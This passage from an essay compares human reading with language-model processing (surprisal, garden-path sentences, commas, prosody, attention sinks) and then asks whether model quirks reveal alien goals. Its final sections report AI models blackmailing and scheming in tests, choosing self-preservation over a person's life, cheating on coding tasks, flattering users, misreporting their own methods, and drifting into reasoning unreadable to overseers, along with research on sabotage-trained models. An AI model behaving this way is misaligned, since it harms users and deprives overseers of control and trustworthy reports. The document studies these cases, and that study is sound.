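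Another possibility is that readers' eyes respond to much simpler statistics than large models learn. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) tested three families of models at many points in training. The more closely a model's surprisal followed bigram surprisal, which is calculated from only the preceding word, the better it predicted reading times. For the time people spent on a word before first leaving it, the correlation between how well a model matched bigram surprisal and how well it predicted reading times was between 0.97 and 0.99.

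Their explanation depends on timing. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs over 100 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. It therefore has to start preparing to move the eyes off a word while it is still retrieving the meaning of the previous one. At that point it may have identified the previous word, but it is unlikely to have worked out what the sentence means so far.

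The correlations, though impressive, don't prove that readers use bigrams, because two quantities that rise and fall together during training could both depend on a third factor. At their best, the neural models also fitted reading times slightly better than raw word counts did, so readers may be sensitive to something else that weaker models learn.

Bigram surprisal can't explain why garden-path sentences slow readers down. In "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation", the word before "deserves" is "file" with or without a comma after "changed", so "deserves" has the same bigram surprisal in both versions and the predicted delay is zero. Michaelov and Levy limit their claim to natural text and don't offer bigrams as a complete account of reading. If they are right, a model could fit everyday reading very well for reasons that have little to do with how people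 understand a difficult sentence.

The part of inverse scaling that comes from models' knowledge doesn't show that models become less human as they improve, because a person who knew where Elvis was born would also expect "Tupelo". Oh and Linzen cite a study in which some training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how experts in those subjects read, although too much training made them worse. Differences in training are enough to explain this part of the gap.

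### Less knowledge and a worse memory

Memory for the text is a stronger candidate for a difference in processing, since a transformer's record of earlier words doesn't fade. When a passage repeats, models can become nearly certain of each word the second time. People predict the repeated words much less accurately, and no amount of reading would give them such exact recall of a long text. People also lose track of who did what in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and surprisal fails to predict how much they slow down at the main verb.

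Oh and Linzen therefore want researchers who study reading to build models that are "less superhuman". They suggest training on no more text than a person would encounter, removing facts that most readers don't know, and weakening the models' access to earlier words. They also suggest rewarding models for spreading their predictions over words with similar meanings. For example, a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born still expects a city, and should find a plausible wrong city fairly easy to read.

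Several studies have found that giving models a bias towards recent words, or showing them only a few words at a time, improves the fit to human reading times. But Thamma and Heilbron reported in 2025 that a humanlike fading memory helped models learn language while making them worse at predicting reading times. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their explanation as preliminary and call for experiments that vary readers' knowledge and memory directly.

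Even if the proposal works for ordinary text, it may not explain why people reread garden-path sentences. The forgetful models in the eye-tracking study did no better on rereading than the others, although there were only two, both based on one theory of forgetting.

### What rereading is for

The idea of a repair stage suggests that readers go back to correct their interpretation. Christianson, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Retracing the garden-path*, doubt that they usually do. They ran two large eye-tracking experiments in which they masked parts of the text to limit rereading. People often misinterpreted the garden paths, and no measure of rereading predicted better comprehension. Only a small share of eye movements followed the route expected of someone returning to the point where they had gone wrong. The researchers conclude that rereading is more often "confirmatory" than "revisionary".

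Other results suggest that rereading can help. Paape and colleagues estimated that repair succeeded 67% to 74% of the time when people reread, and 40% to 43% when they rethought the sentence without rereading. But their model predicted more correct interpretations after rereading than people achieved, so the first figure may be too high. Clark, Levy and Gibson reported in 2026 that readers do return to particular words when those words could plausibly be mistakes in the text. People may reread more systematically when they suspect a misprint than when the grammar has misled them.

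Timkey and colleagues describe an earlier study that recorded people's eye movements and brain activity together as they read sentences with an anomaly at the end. When people looked back at earlier words, their brains also produced a large response called the P600, which researchers have linked to detecting errors and to difficulty fitting a word into its context. This suggests that people go back because they notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that they then fix it.

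If people reread mainly to check what they read, the extra 584 milliseconds may reflect doubt more than the work of building a new structure. Surprisal would still fail to predict the extra time. But the lack of signs of reanalysis in Gemma would be weaker evidence that it differs from people, because people may often keep the wrong reading too.

### Surprisal is not a model's effort

Researchers calculate surprisal from a model's output, and it doesn't measure how much computation the model did. A standard transformer does almost the same amount for an expected token as for an unexpected one. The eye-tracking results therefore don't show that garden paths are easy for models.

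Surprisal is also measured too early to match rereading. People reread after they have seen "deserves", but a model calculates the word's probability from the words before it, so surprisal can't reflect any difficulty the model has in processing the word afterwards. A model also can't go back and reread as people do, and it has less need to because every earlier word is still available to it.

In these experiments, therefore, the predictability of each word did not fully explain people's reading difficulty, which counts against the strong form of surprisal theory. The experiments are weaker evidence about what models do when a sentence turns out to have an unexpected structure. Hanna and Mueller's work on the internals of models addresses that question more directly.

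The difference matters when developers use one AI system to simulate the users of another. NSF gives the example of an assistant that explains how to put up a shelf but leaves it unclear whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud. If a simulated user doesn't get confused where a person would, the developers may miss the problem. The concern is reasonable, but the eye-tracking study, which tested the probabilities of older models, didn't test whether a current chatbot could spot the ambiguity when asked to play a confused customer.

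For models that reason before answering, the length of the reasoning may be a better counterpart to rereading than surprisal. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at greater length about everyday problems that people found harder, and researchers could test whether such models also reason longer about garden paths than about the same sentences with a comma. They would need to ask about something other than the grammar, because a question that draws attention to the ambiguity could lengthen the reasoning even if the model had no trouble with the sentence.

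## Pauses and intonation for people, punctuation for models

The pause after "hunted" keeps listeners from taking the next noun as its object, because speakers rarely pause that way between a short verb and its object. Speakers also stretch "hunted" and change its pitch, so listeners have no mistake to correct when they hear "ran". A comma can do the same for readers, but it's harder to say whether it does so for a model that has never heard a pause.

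### What listeners get from a pause

In a 1999 study, Margaret Kjelgaard and Shari Speer played people sentences such as "When Roger leaves the house is dark". Some recordings had a boundary after "leaves", where the grammar needs one. Some had it after "house", which suits the wrong reading (Roger leaves the house), and the rest had neutral phrasing. With the boundary in the right place, people found these sentences about as easy as "When Roger leaves the house it's dark", which isn't a garden path. With the boundary in the wrong place, they did worse than with neutral phrasing, so a speaker's phrasing can also lead listeners into a garden path.

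Ordinary speakers are less dependable than these recordings. Jesse Snedeker and John Trueswell (2003) had one person tell another to "tap the frog with the flower", which can mean using the flower to tap the frog or tapping the frog that has a flower. When the speaker's toys allowed both meanings, speakers said the sentence differently for each, and listeners usually understood them. When the toys allowed only one meaning, the difference mostly disappeared, and listeners did little better than guess. Tanya Kraljic and Susan Brennan later found that speakers marked the phrase boundaries in such sentences whether or not the listener needed them to, so it's unclear how far people can count on hearing a helpful pause.

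Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, measured how much pauses and word lengths reveal about grammar in general. They trained models to predict the structure of a sentence from its words, its pauses or the lengths of its words. In unscripted English conversations, word lengths alone reduced the uncertainty about structure by about 9%, while the words alone reduced it by 86%. Once a model had the words, adding the pauses or word lengths didn't help. (The estimates got slightly worse, which extra information can't really cause, so the method may have missed something.)

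On average, prosody mostly repeats information already in the words. Garden-path sentences are an exception, but they are too rare to affect an average over 298,000 sentences.

Prosody is most reliable as a sign of where sentences end. In *Prosodic features improve sentence segmentation and parsing*, Nielsen, Goldwater and Steedman (2023) used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, on telephone conversations. In a version that first divided the speech into sentences, prosody raised the score for finding the boundaries from 67.0 to 77.4 out of 100, but the score for grammatical structure rose only from 84.7 to 85.6.

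### Readers who hear a comma

Silent readers may supply some of the missing prosody themselves. The psycholinguist Janet Dean Fodor proposed, in her implicit prosody hypothesis, that they give a sentence its most natural intonation and that this influences how they interpret it.

One of the main uses of Fodor's account is to explain how people read sentences such as "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony". English readers tend to think the actress was on the balcony, while Spanish readers tend to think the servant was. On Fodor's account, this difference could arise because speakers of the two languages tend to put boundaries in different places. A boundary before "who" keeps "the servant of the actress" together, making it easier to connect the balcony with the servant. Long clauses are more likely to have a boundary before them, and readers do connect long clauses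 with the first noun more often than they do short ones. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can record the intonation in a reader's head, and clause length could matter for other reasons, such as memory.

Brain recordings offer more direct evidence. In 1999, Karsten Steinhauer and colleagues reported that electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow positive wave when German listeners reached a boundary in a spoken sentence. They named this wave the closure positive shift. Steinhauer and Angela Friederici then found a similar wave when silent readers reached a comma, although other signs of inner speech were weaker. Readers' responses to commas also depended on their own punctuation habits.

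The shared response could mean that a comma makes readers "hear" a boundary, or only that people close off a phrase in the same way whatever the cue. The first explanation has some extra support, because the melody of speech also produced the wave when the words were removed.

Commas help people understand garden-path sentences. In one of the 2001 experiments by Christianson and colleagues, people rejected the wrong reading 35.4% of the time without a comma and 73.4% with one.

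### What a comma does for a model

In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested four older models on the 24 sentences from that experiment, with and without the comma. They presented each sentence in five stages, for example "While the man hunted", "the deer", "that was brown and graceful", "ran" and the rest of the sentence. After each stage, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as answers to a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?"

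Without the comma, all four models still favoured "yes" after "ran". With the comma, three of them (Llama 2, GPT-2 and Flan-T5) gave significantly more correct answers at the end of the sentence. Llama 2's accuracy was close to people's with and without the comma. The fourth model, RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, matched people poorly.

The comma didn't seem to affect Llama 2 the way a pause affects a listener, though. The model still favoured "yes" after "While the man hunted, the deer that was brown and graceful", and began to change its answer only at "ran". If it had used the comma to keep "the deer" out of the first clause, "ran" should have made less difference. But "yes" is also a reasonable answer before "ran", so we can't tell from the answers alone what structure the model had built.

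Li and colleagues also tried to recover that structure from the internal activity of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. By the end of the sentence, GPT-2 had shifted to the correct structure in 16.7% of sentences without a comma and 50.0% of those with one. For RoBERTa, the figures were 45.8% and 62.5%. The researchers compared these figures with people's accuracy on the question, but the two aren't really comparable. Shifts are also an awkward measure for sentences with a comma, because a reader who used the comma properly would have nothing to correct.

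Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, has clearer evidence from 24 newer and older models with downloadable weights and up to 70 billion parameters. Ding gave the models a garden-path sentence followed by the start of a new one, such as "While the nurse washed the baby", and compared the probability that the nurse washed the baby with the probability that "the baby" began a new clause. If the wrong reading of the first sentence lingers, it should raise the probability that the nurse washed the baby.

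The difficulty is that a missing comma might have its own effect, and so might the choice of verb. Ding therefore replaced "hunted" with "slept", which can't take an object, and calculated:

residue = (hunted − slept, both without a comma) − (hunted − slept, both with a comma)

Each term is the model's preference, in log odds, for making "the baby" an object after reading that version. Each bracket compares sentences with the same punctuation, and the two brackets use the same verbs. The result is the part of the effect that requires both a missing comma and a verb that could take an object.

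The residue was positive in all 22 models in the main test, and on average it roughly doubled the odds that the nurse washed the baby. In log odds, that was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer.

To find the source of the residue, Ding replaced nine models' internal record of "the deer" with the record from the version with a comma. This removed about 63% of the residue on average, and nearly all of it in the two largest models. Replacing the record of "ran into the woods" removed almost none. So in these models, a comma changes the record of the next noun before "ran" arrives, much as a pause is supposed to do for a listener. In seven models, a simple classifier trained on sentences without commas also labeled nouns after a comma as subjects or objects from their records, with 96% to 99% accuracy.

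### Copying the missing comma

Comma use is also part of a writer's style, and models are sensitive to that. In a 2006 experiment, people read a sentence and then completed aloud a fragment such as "While the nurse washed".

Roger van Gompel and colleagues found that 33.6% of the completions gave "washed" an object after a garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma, apparently because the wrong reading had lingered.

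When Ding ran the same comparison on 12 models, most of the Llama and Qwen models showed the opposite result. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the verb an object 17.6 percentage points less often after a garden path. This happened because the models imitated the missing comma. Up to 29% of their completions after a garden path were also garden paths, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried", compared with at most 2.4% after a sentence with a comma. When Ding excluded these completions, all 12 models showed the human pattern.

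The people spoke their answers, so they had no commas to leave out. Someone who looked only at the first result would have missed this and reported a striking difference between people and models. A fairer comparison would have people type their answers.

Imitation doesn't explain the residue itself. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" also lacks a comma, but "they" can't be the object of "hunted". If the models had only learned that this writer omits commas, this sentence should have had the same effect as the garden-path sentence. The garden-path sentence had a larger effect in all 22 models.

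### Parsers that depend on punctuation

Older language software could depend too heavily on punctuation. Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018), in *Nightmare at test time*, removed the punctuation from newspaper sentences and gave them to five parsers. The best parser connected 8.2% of words incorrectly in the original text and 13.1% without punctuation, an increase of about 60%. The errors of the two parsers that didn't use neural networks rose by less than 40%. Scattering extra commas and full stops through the text caused even more errors than removing punctuation.

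The researchers contrast this with human reading, citing a 1978 paper for the claim that people cope well with unusual punctuation. That is probably true of most sentences, where the words make the structure clear, but not of garden-path sentences, where a single comma roughly doubled people's accuracy.

The same study shows that the dependence came from training. When the researchers trained the best parser to ignore commas and full stops, it scored 89.8% no matter how they changed the punctuation. Ignoring punctuation lowered its score by two points on normal text and raised it by three on text with no punctuation. A system that fails without commas may have learned from text that nearly always had them.

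### Models that can hear

Some models now process recorded speech directly, so researchers can test whether they use pauses as listeners do. *DEBATE* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Mandarin, which is written without spaces between words, so readers can divide many sentences in two ways. Ten native speakers recorded 401 such sentences, pausing where the intended meaning required. Three models received each recording, with an instruction to pay attention to the pauses, and chose between two meanings.

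Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.0 Flash both chose correctly 68% of the time, and Qwen2-Audio 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Three human volunteers did better than all the models on a sample of 50 recordings. The models may have used the pauses even less than their scores suggest, because a model could beat 50% by choosing the more likely meaning without using the sound. The researchers didn't check for this by testing the models on the written sentences alone.

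Stress is harder for models than pauses are. In "I didn't say she stole the money", the meaning depends on which word the speaker emphasises. For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had an actor record English sentences with different emphasis and asked models which of two meanings the speaker intended.

| Who answered | What they received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recording | 92.6% |
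| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recording | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o's audio version | Recording | 68.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Recording | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio after extra training | Recording | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | Written sentence with the stressed words marked | 86.2% |

GPT-4o did far better with written emphasis marks than its audio version did with the actor's voice. GPT-4o could evidently interpret emphasis, but the audio version had trouble detecting it in the sound. Extra training on about 17,000 computer-generated recordings raised Qwen2-Audio's score by 33 points, so the weakness came largely from a lack of relevant examples.

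A model can fail such a test because it didn't detect the speaker's tone, or because it detected the tone but didn't use it. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) separated these possibilities in four audio models. The models had to tell questions from statements with the same or nearly the same words, or identify the speaker's emotion. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, the researchers could read the right category from the model's internal activity shortly before it answered. In seven of those eight, the model still did worse with the recording than with a transcript that stated the tone in words.

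The internal signal was much weaker for questions and statements than for emotions. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the models became biased toward the corresponding answer in general, but no better at telling the recordings apart. It is therefore fair to say that the models ignored emotion, but less certain that they ignored intonation.

None of these three studies used spoken garden paths like the deer sentence, and stronger audio models have appeared since. An obvious next test would be to play Kjelgaard and Speer's recordings to a current model, including those with the boundary in the wrong place. A model that used the pause as people do should do worse when the pause is misleading.

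### How a full stop can hold a sentence

Punctuation also has a use inside text models that it may not have for readers. A transformer keeps a separate record for each token, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Information passes between these records only through attention. An attention head computes a score for how well the current token matches each token up to that point, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then collects information in proportion to the weights:

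information collected = sum over tokens so far of (weight × that token's contribution)

In "John hates parties.", a model's record for "hates" can't include what John hates, because "parties" comes later. The full stop is the first token that can draw on the whole sentence, and it has little meaning of its own. If John's attitude matters 50 words later, the model can retrieve it either from "hates" and "parties" separately or from a summary stored at the full stop.

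Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models store information about a text's sentiment at commas as well as at other tokens. They first identified a pattern in the models' internal activations that tracked whether the text was positive or negative. They then tested Pythia-2.8B, a small model, by erasing this pattern as it processed film reviews that contained commas and that it had previously classified correctly. Erasing the pattern from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Erasing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full effect. Erasing random patterns made almost no difference.

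Another experiment used short stories. In a typical one, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The text ends with "John feels very", and the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred "nervous" to "excited". Swapping the contents of the phrases about parties for their opposites, while leaving the commas alone, weakened the preference by 38%. Swapping only the commas weakened it by 37%. (The researchers had fixed the attention weights so that the model couldn't compensate by attending to other tokens, which may make the commas look more important than they normally are.)

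The summaries mattered more over longer distances. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them when the next sentence followed immediately, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

The models stored summaries of sentiment at the word "movie" and at repeated names, as well as at punctuation. These tokens all come after the important words, so their position probably matters more than the punctuation mark.

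### Three models, three results

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how far this extends to reasoning. They trained three small models to answer puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set some of the records at a given layer to zero. The records for the full stops and question mark are necessary at that layer if the model fails without them, and sufficient if it succeeds when they are the only ones left.

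| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek (1.3 billion) | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | None |

GPT-2 could still answer well without any of the puzzle's words in its last five layers, as long as it kept the punctuation. The question mark alone accounted for much of this effect. In puzzles like the one about Harry, the question mark is also the last token, from which models of this kind normally produce their answer. The information needed for the answer therefore has to be at the last token by the later layers, whether or not that token is a punctuation mark.

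A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took the record of the first full stop in one text, such as the one after "Ben is purple", and used it to replace the record of the full stop after "Dave is nice". They then asked the model whether Ben was purple. If the full stop's record held the content of the sentence, the model should answer as though it had read about Ben. The swap worked best at the fourth layer in both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, where it raised DeepSeek's rate of such answers from about 20% to about 60%. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

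Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from how much text each model can take in at once, or from Gemma having been trained partly to imitate a larger model. The researchers' own training on the puzzles could also be responsible. They adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters but made only small additions to the other two models, so GPT-2 had more opportunity to develop a special use for punctuation. The three models differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

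In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues measured how well they could reconstruct the earlier text from the record of a single token. They found that punctuation marks and words such as "the" held a surprising amount of it. Deleting such tokens from the input also lowered models' scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of reading long documents. The reconstruction is good evidence that the information is there, but the deletions are weaker evidence that models rely on it, because text without commas and articles is unlike nearly everything the models trained on. Søgaard and colleagues' parsers also failed on such text, and their failure could be explained without supposing that they stored summaries at the commas.

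### Attention sinks

A token can receive a lot of attention without storing anything useful. The weights in an attention head must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to collect still has to put its weight somewhere. Models learn to put it on a token that contributes almost nothing, usually the first one in the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 95% of its weight to the first token, whose contribution is close to zero. The head then adds very little to the current token, which is the right result if there was nothing to add. Someone looking only at the weights would think the first word was the most important in the text.

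Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model needs tokens in the sink positions, but that their content matters little. When they dropped the earliest tokens from a model's memory during a long text, its predictions became much worse. Keeping the first four tokens prevented this, and replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well.

Full stops can be sinks too. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that in one Llama 2 model, the first full stop or line break had some of the same extreme internal values as the first token and attracted attention in the same way. So heavy attention to a full stop doesn't show that it holds a summary. A model's failure without the full stop doesn't show this either, since removing a sink can also do serious damage.

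Swapping contents is a better test. Replacing one sink's contents with another's should change almost nothing, while replacing a summary should change the answer to fit the new contents. By this test, the commas in the party stories and the first full stops in GPT-2 and DeepSeek hold summaries. Erasing only the sentiment pattern is also good evidence, because it leaves the rest of the token in place.

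### Is this alien?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that models have alien minds, and one of the oddities they cite is that models summarise a sentence at its punctuation. Human readers do something that looks related. Since at least 1980, when Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter described the effect, eye-tracking studies have found that people spend extra time on the last word of a clause or sentence. The usual explanation is that they are putting the parts together, which they can't finish until they have read them all. For the same reason, a full stop is a useful place for a model to collect information.

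Masako Hirotani, Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner argued in 2006 that some of the extra time instead reflects implicit prosody, so that readers pause at a comma partly because a speaker would. But in 2022, Clara Meister and colleagues found that the surprisal of earlier words often helped predict how long people spent at the end of a sentence, though not on words in the middle. This fits the idea that readers at the end of a sentence are still processing what came before.

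Memory experiments also suggest that people process a sentence as a unit when it ends. In 1971, Robert Jarvella interrupted people who were listening to a story and asked them to write down what they had just heard. They remembered the wording of a clause much better if it was part of the current sentence than if it was part of the previous one, even when it was equally far back. People seem to remember the words until the sentence ends, and afterward mostly remember the meaning.

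People and models still differ in clear ways. A reader spends longer at the end of a sentence, while a model does almost no extra computation there. A model also keeps its record of every word alongside the summary and can use either. And a model attaches its summary to the full stop itself, which is hard to imagine in a person. This follows from the design of a transformer, which has nowhere to keep information about a text except in the records of its tokens.

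If the shared explanation is right, a model should store more information at a comma that ends a clause than at one in a list such as "apples, pears and plums", just as readers should have more to put together at the end of a clause. Tigges and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds of comma. If models stored as much at list commas, the resemblance to readers would look more superficial.

The habit also varies across language models. The clearest examples come from models with fewer than three billion parameters, and Gemma showed little sign of it. Ding's tests of corrections suggest that larger models vary as well. The tests stated that a meeting was on Thursday, then corrected the day to Monday. In eight of nine models, "Thursday" still influenced later predictions. In six of the nine, this influence depended on later tokens that carried it forward from the original statement. In the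 other three, including the two largest, at least half of it came directly from the original statement.

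## What an error can show about a model's goals

Inferring a model's goals from a quirk, such as storing a sentence's content at its full stop, takes three steps. The quirk has to show that the model processes text differently from people, that difference has to make it reason differently, and the different reasoning has to give it different goals.

### Three steps from a quirk to a goal

Even fairly convincing steps lose most of their force when someone chains them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an odd error raises your confidence that a model processes sentences in an unhuman way from 50% to 90%. You think unhuman reasoning is 70% likely if the processing is unhuman and 40% likely if it isn't. You also think unhuman goals are 50% likely with unhuman reasoning and 40% likely without it. If each step affects only the next one, then:

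change in confidence about goals = (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.012

The error nearly settled the question about processing, but it moved the question about goals by about one percentage point.

Researchers can sometimes safely infer that a model works in an unhumanlike way, as they could after tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. An odd answer alone is weaker evidence, since it may result from how the text was split into tokens or from the test itself.

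Among people, the second step often fails. In 2019 Marianna Stella and Paul Engelhardt gave garden-path sentences to 50 adults with dyslexia and 50 without. The group with dyslexia understood the sentences less well and spent longer on the words that show the first reading was wrong. Lucia Pozzan and John Trueswell reported in 2016 that adults who had learned English as a second language had more trouble than native speakers with instructions such as "Put the frog on the napkin into the box". Skilled deaf readers take in more text at a glance than hearing readers and reread less, according to a 2015 review by Nathalie Bélanger and Keith Rayner. We can't infer from these differences how any of these people weigh an argument, let alone what they want.

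All these readers have human brains and human lives, so we have plenty of other reasons to expect humanlike goals from them. The comparison therefore shows only that a difference in reading doesn't produce strange goals by itself.

The reasoning that models write out can fill up with odd or apparently nonsensical language. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, traces this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model tries problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. If training rewards only the answer, it doesn't keep the wording close to ordinary English. Koller proves that this kind of training allows the language to drift without limit, while training on example texts doesn't. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned tasks that the base model couldn't already be made to do.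 Koller also proves that restricting the drift restricts the model's expected reward.

Drift in the language of a model's written reasoning is better evidence about how it reasons than a misread sentence is. But a mathematician's private shorthand can also be unreadable, and it doesn't reveal the mathematician's goals. Drift matters for goals mostly because it can make a model's reasoning unreadable to developers, who read it to find out what the model is trying to do.

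The third step is no more reliable, since a hunter and an opponent of hunting can misread the deer sentence in the same way.

Strange errors and strange goals could both come from training that nobody fully controls. If so, finding one should make us expect the other, even if neither causes the other. I think this is the most useful way to interpret glitch tokens such as SolidGoldMagikarp, which show that training can produce behavior nobody intended. But developers work much harder on how a model treats its users than on how it handles an odd token, so unintended behavior in one area is a poor guide to the other.

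### When humanlike talk stops being evidence

People who think models are alien have a better reply than defending the chain. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when an actress plays an angry character, we know that she has been angry before and may be drawing on that experience. We don't know this about a model, so sounding angry is much weaker evidence that it is angry. The same goes for sounding kind. They conclude that anyone who infers that a model is humanlike inside from the way it talks needs an additional argument.

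This reply uses a different kind of counter-evidence. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting evidence, which counts against a conclusion, from undercutting evidence, which counts against the grounds for it. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the person who painted it tells you that it's white, you have rebutting evidence. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have undercutting evidence, because the wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

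Undercutting evidence makes an observation equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose you start at 50% on whether a model has humanlike goals, and you judge that it would talk kindly with a probability of 0.9 if it has them and 0.3 if it doesn't. Hearing it talk kindly raises your estimate to 75%. You then learn that developers trained the model to talk kindly, and that it would do so with a probability of 0.9 whatever its goals. The ratio of the two probabilities was 3 and is now 1, so your estimate returns to 50%.

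You don't go below 50%, though. To be confident that the goals are alien, you need either rebutting evidence or a low starting point. Yudkowsky and Soares start low because they think most goals that could lead an AI to play a friendly role would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them. That is a separate argument, and reading errors don't support it.

Some quirks weaken our evidence about a model's goals more than others. Misreading the chef sentence hardly weakens it, because trust in a speaker doesn't depend on how they handle relative clauses. The addition finding weakens it more. Claude described a method it hadn't used, in words that could have come from human writing, and its account of what it wants could come from the same source. (People also misreport their motives, but we have other evidence about people.) In the reworded moral scenarios, a model that condemns shaving an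 elder's beard almost as strongly as shaming him may be responding to familiar wording, so its humane verdicts on ordinary cases are weaker evidence of humane values.

Sinister statements can be undercut as evidence of a model's goals too. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, so the model probably got the idea from those stories. If this kind of explanation is a reason to dismiss a model's friendly statements, it is also a reason to dismiss most of its threats.

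### The critics who ask for evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence for alien preferences. The chapter with the main argument contains a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an invented AI company, but by their account effectively no empirical research. The closest thing they found was a list of six cases in the book's online material:

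- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming in tests
- several models choosing, in an invented scenario, to let a person die to preserve themselves
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks
- Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update
- chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviours are "distinctly human" and therefore support the opposite conclusion.

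Flattery, blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours, but inferring from them that a model has humanlike drives assumes the point in dispute. A person might cheat on a coding task, and so might a system that had learned only to pursue high scores. If such behaviour is about as likely with humanlike drives as without them, it is weak evidence either way.

Barnett and colleagues also compare suspicion of friendly models to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because our confidence in the colleague rests on a lifetime of knowing people. It is harder to answer their broader complaint that, if kind behaviour by today's models never counts against the theory, its supporters should say what would.

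They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life, while training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think training is closer to how people learn, and that people mostly absorb what their upbringing teaches. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. Experiments can investigate whether models absorb the lesson their developers intended or something else that scored equally well in training.

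One commenter on the essay thought "alien" was a distraction, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

### Strange machinery, familiar characters

A model's machinery could also be strange while its goals come from human writing. According to the persona selection model, a network that learns to predict text learns to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The goals that matter are the Assistant's, and they resemble those of characters in the training text.

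Marks and colleagues draw much of their support from a strange result. A model trained to slip security flaws into code may later express a wish to harm people, though the code had nothing to do with harming people. This makes sense if training changes the model's estimate of what sort of character the Assistant is, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. The same training does not have this effect when the user openly asks for insecure code. Researchers found that the feature inside GPT-4o with the most control over the change was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Post-training also makes models slightly worse at predicting people, which fits this explanation because a model that has settled on one character should be worse at playing others.

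The view can explain odd mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better, but was writing a character in both cases. The author would be doing something else only if the number had another purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers. Marks and colleagues think that most of models' strange errors resemble the ignorant author's, in that the model has humanlike intentions but lacks the ability to carry them out.

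This explanation is convenient for defenders of the view, who could attribute almost any odd error to a lack of ability. But it does identify a kind of behaviour that would count against the view, and it gives a reason why misreadings may have no bearing on goals. It also doesn't imply that models are safe, since Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment.

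Researchers are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character accounts for. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and the Assistant is a mask. At the other, the network has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. One experiment fits neither extreme neatly. In it, a user proposes a coin flip to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will solve a dice problem or plan a mass poisoning, and the model predicts the result the user will report. It gave "heads", which led to the dice problem, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it usually favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the base model typically stayed near 50%. Preferences from post-training therefore affected the model's predictions of the user's text as well as what it wrote as the Assistant. But these were still the Assistant's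 preferences, and they don't look alien.

Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken their account. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a character in a text.

### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

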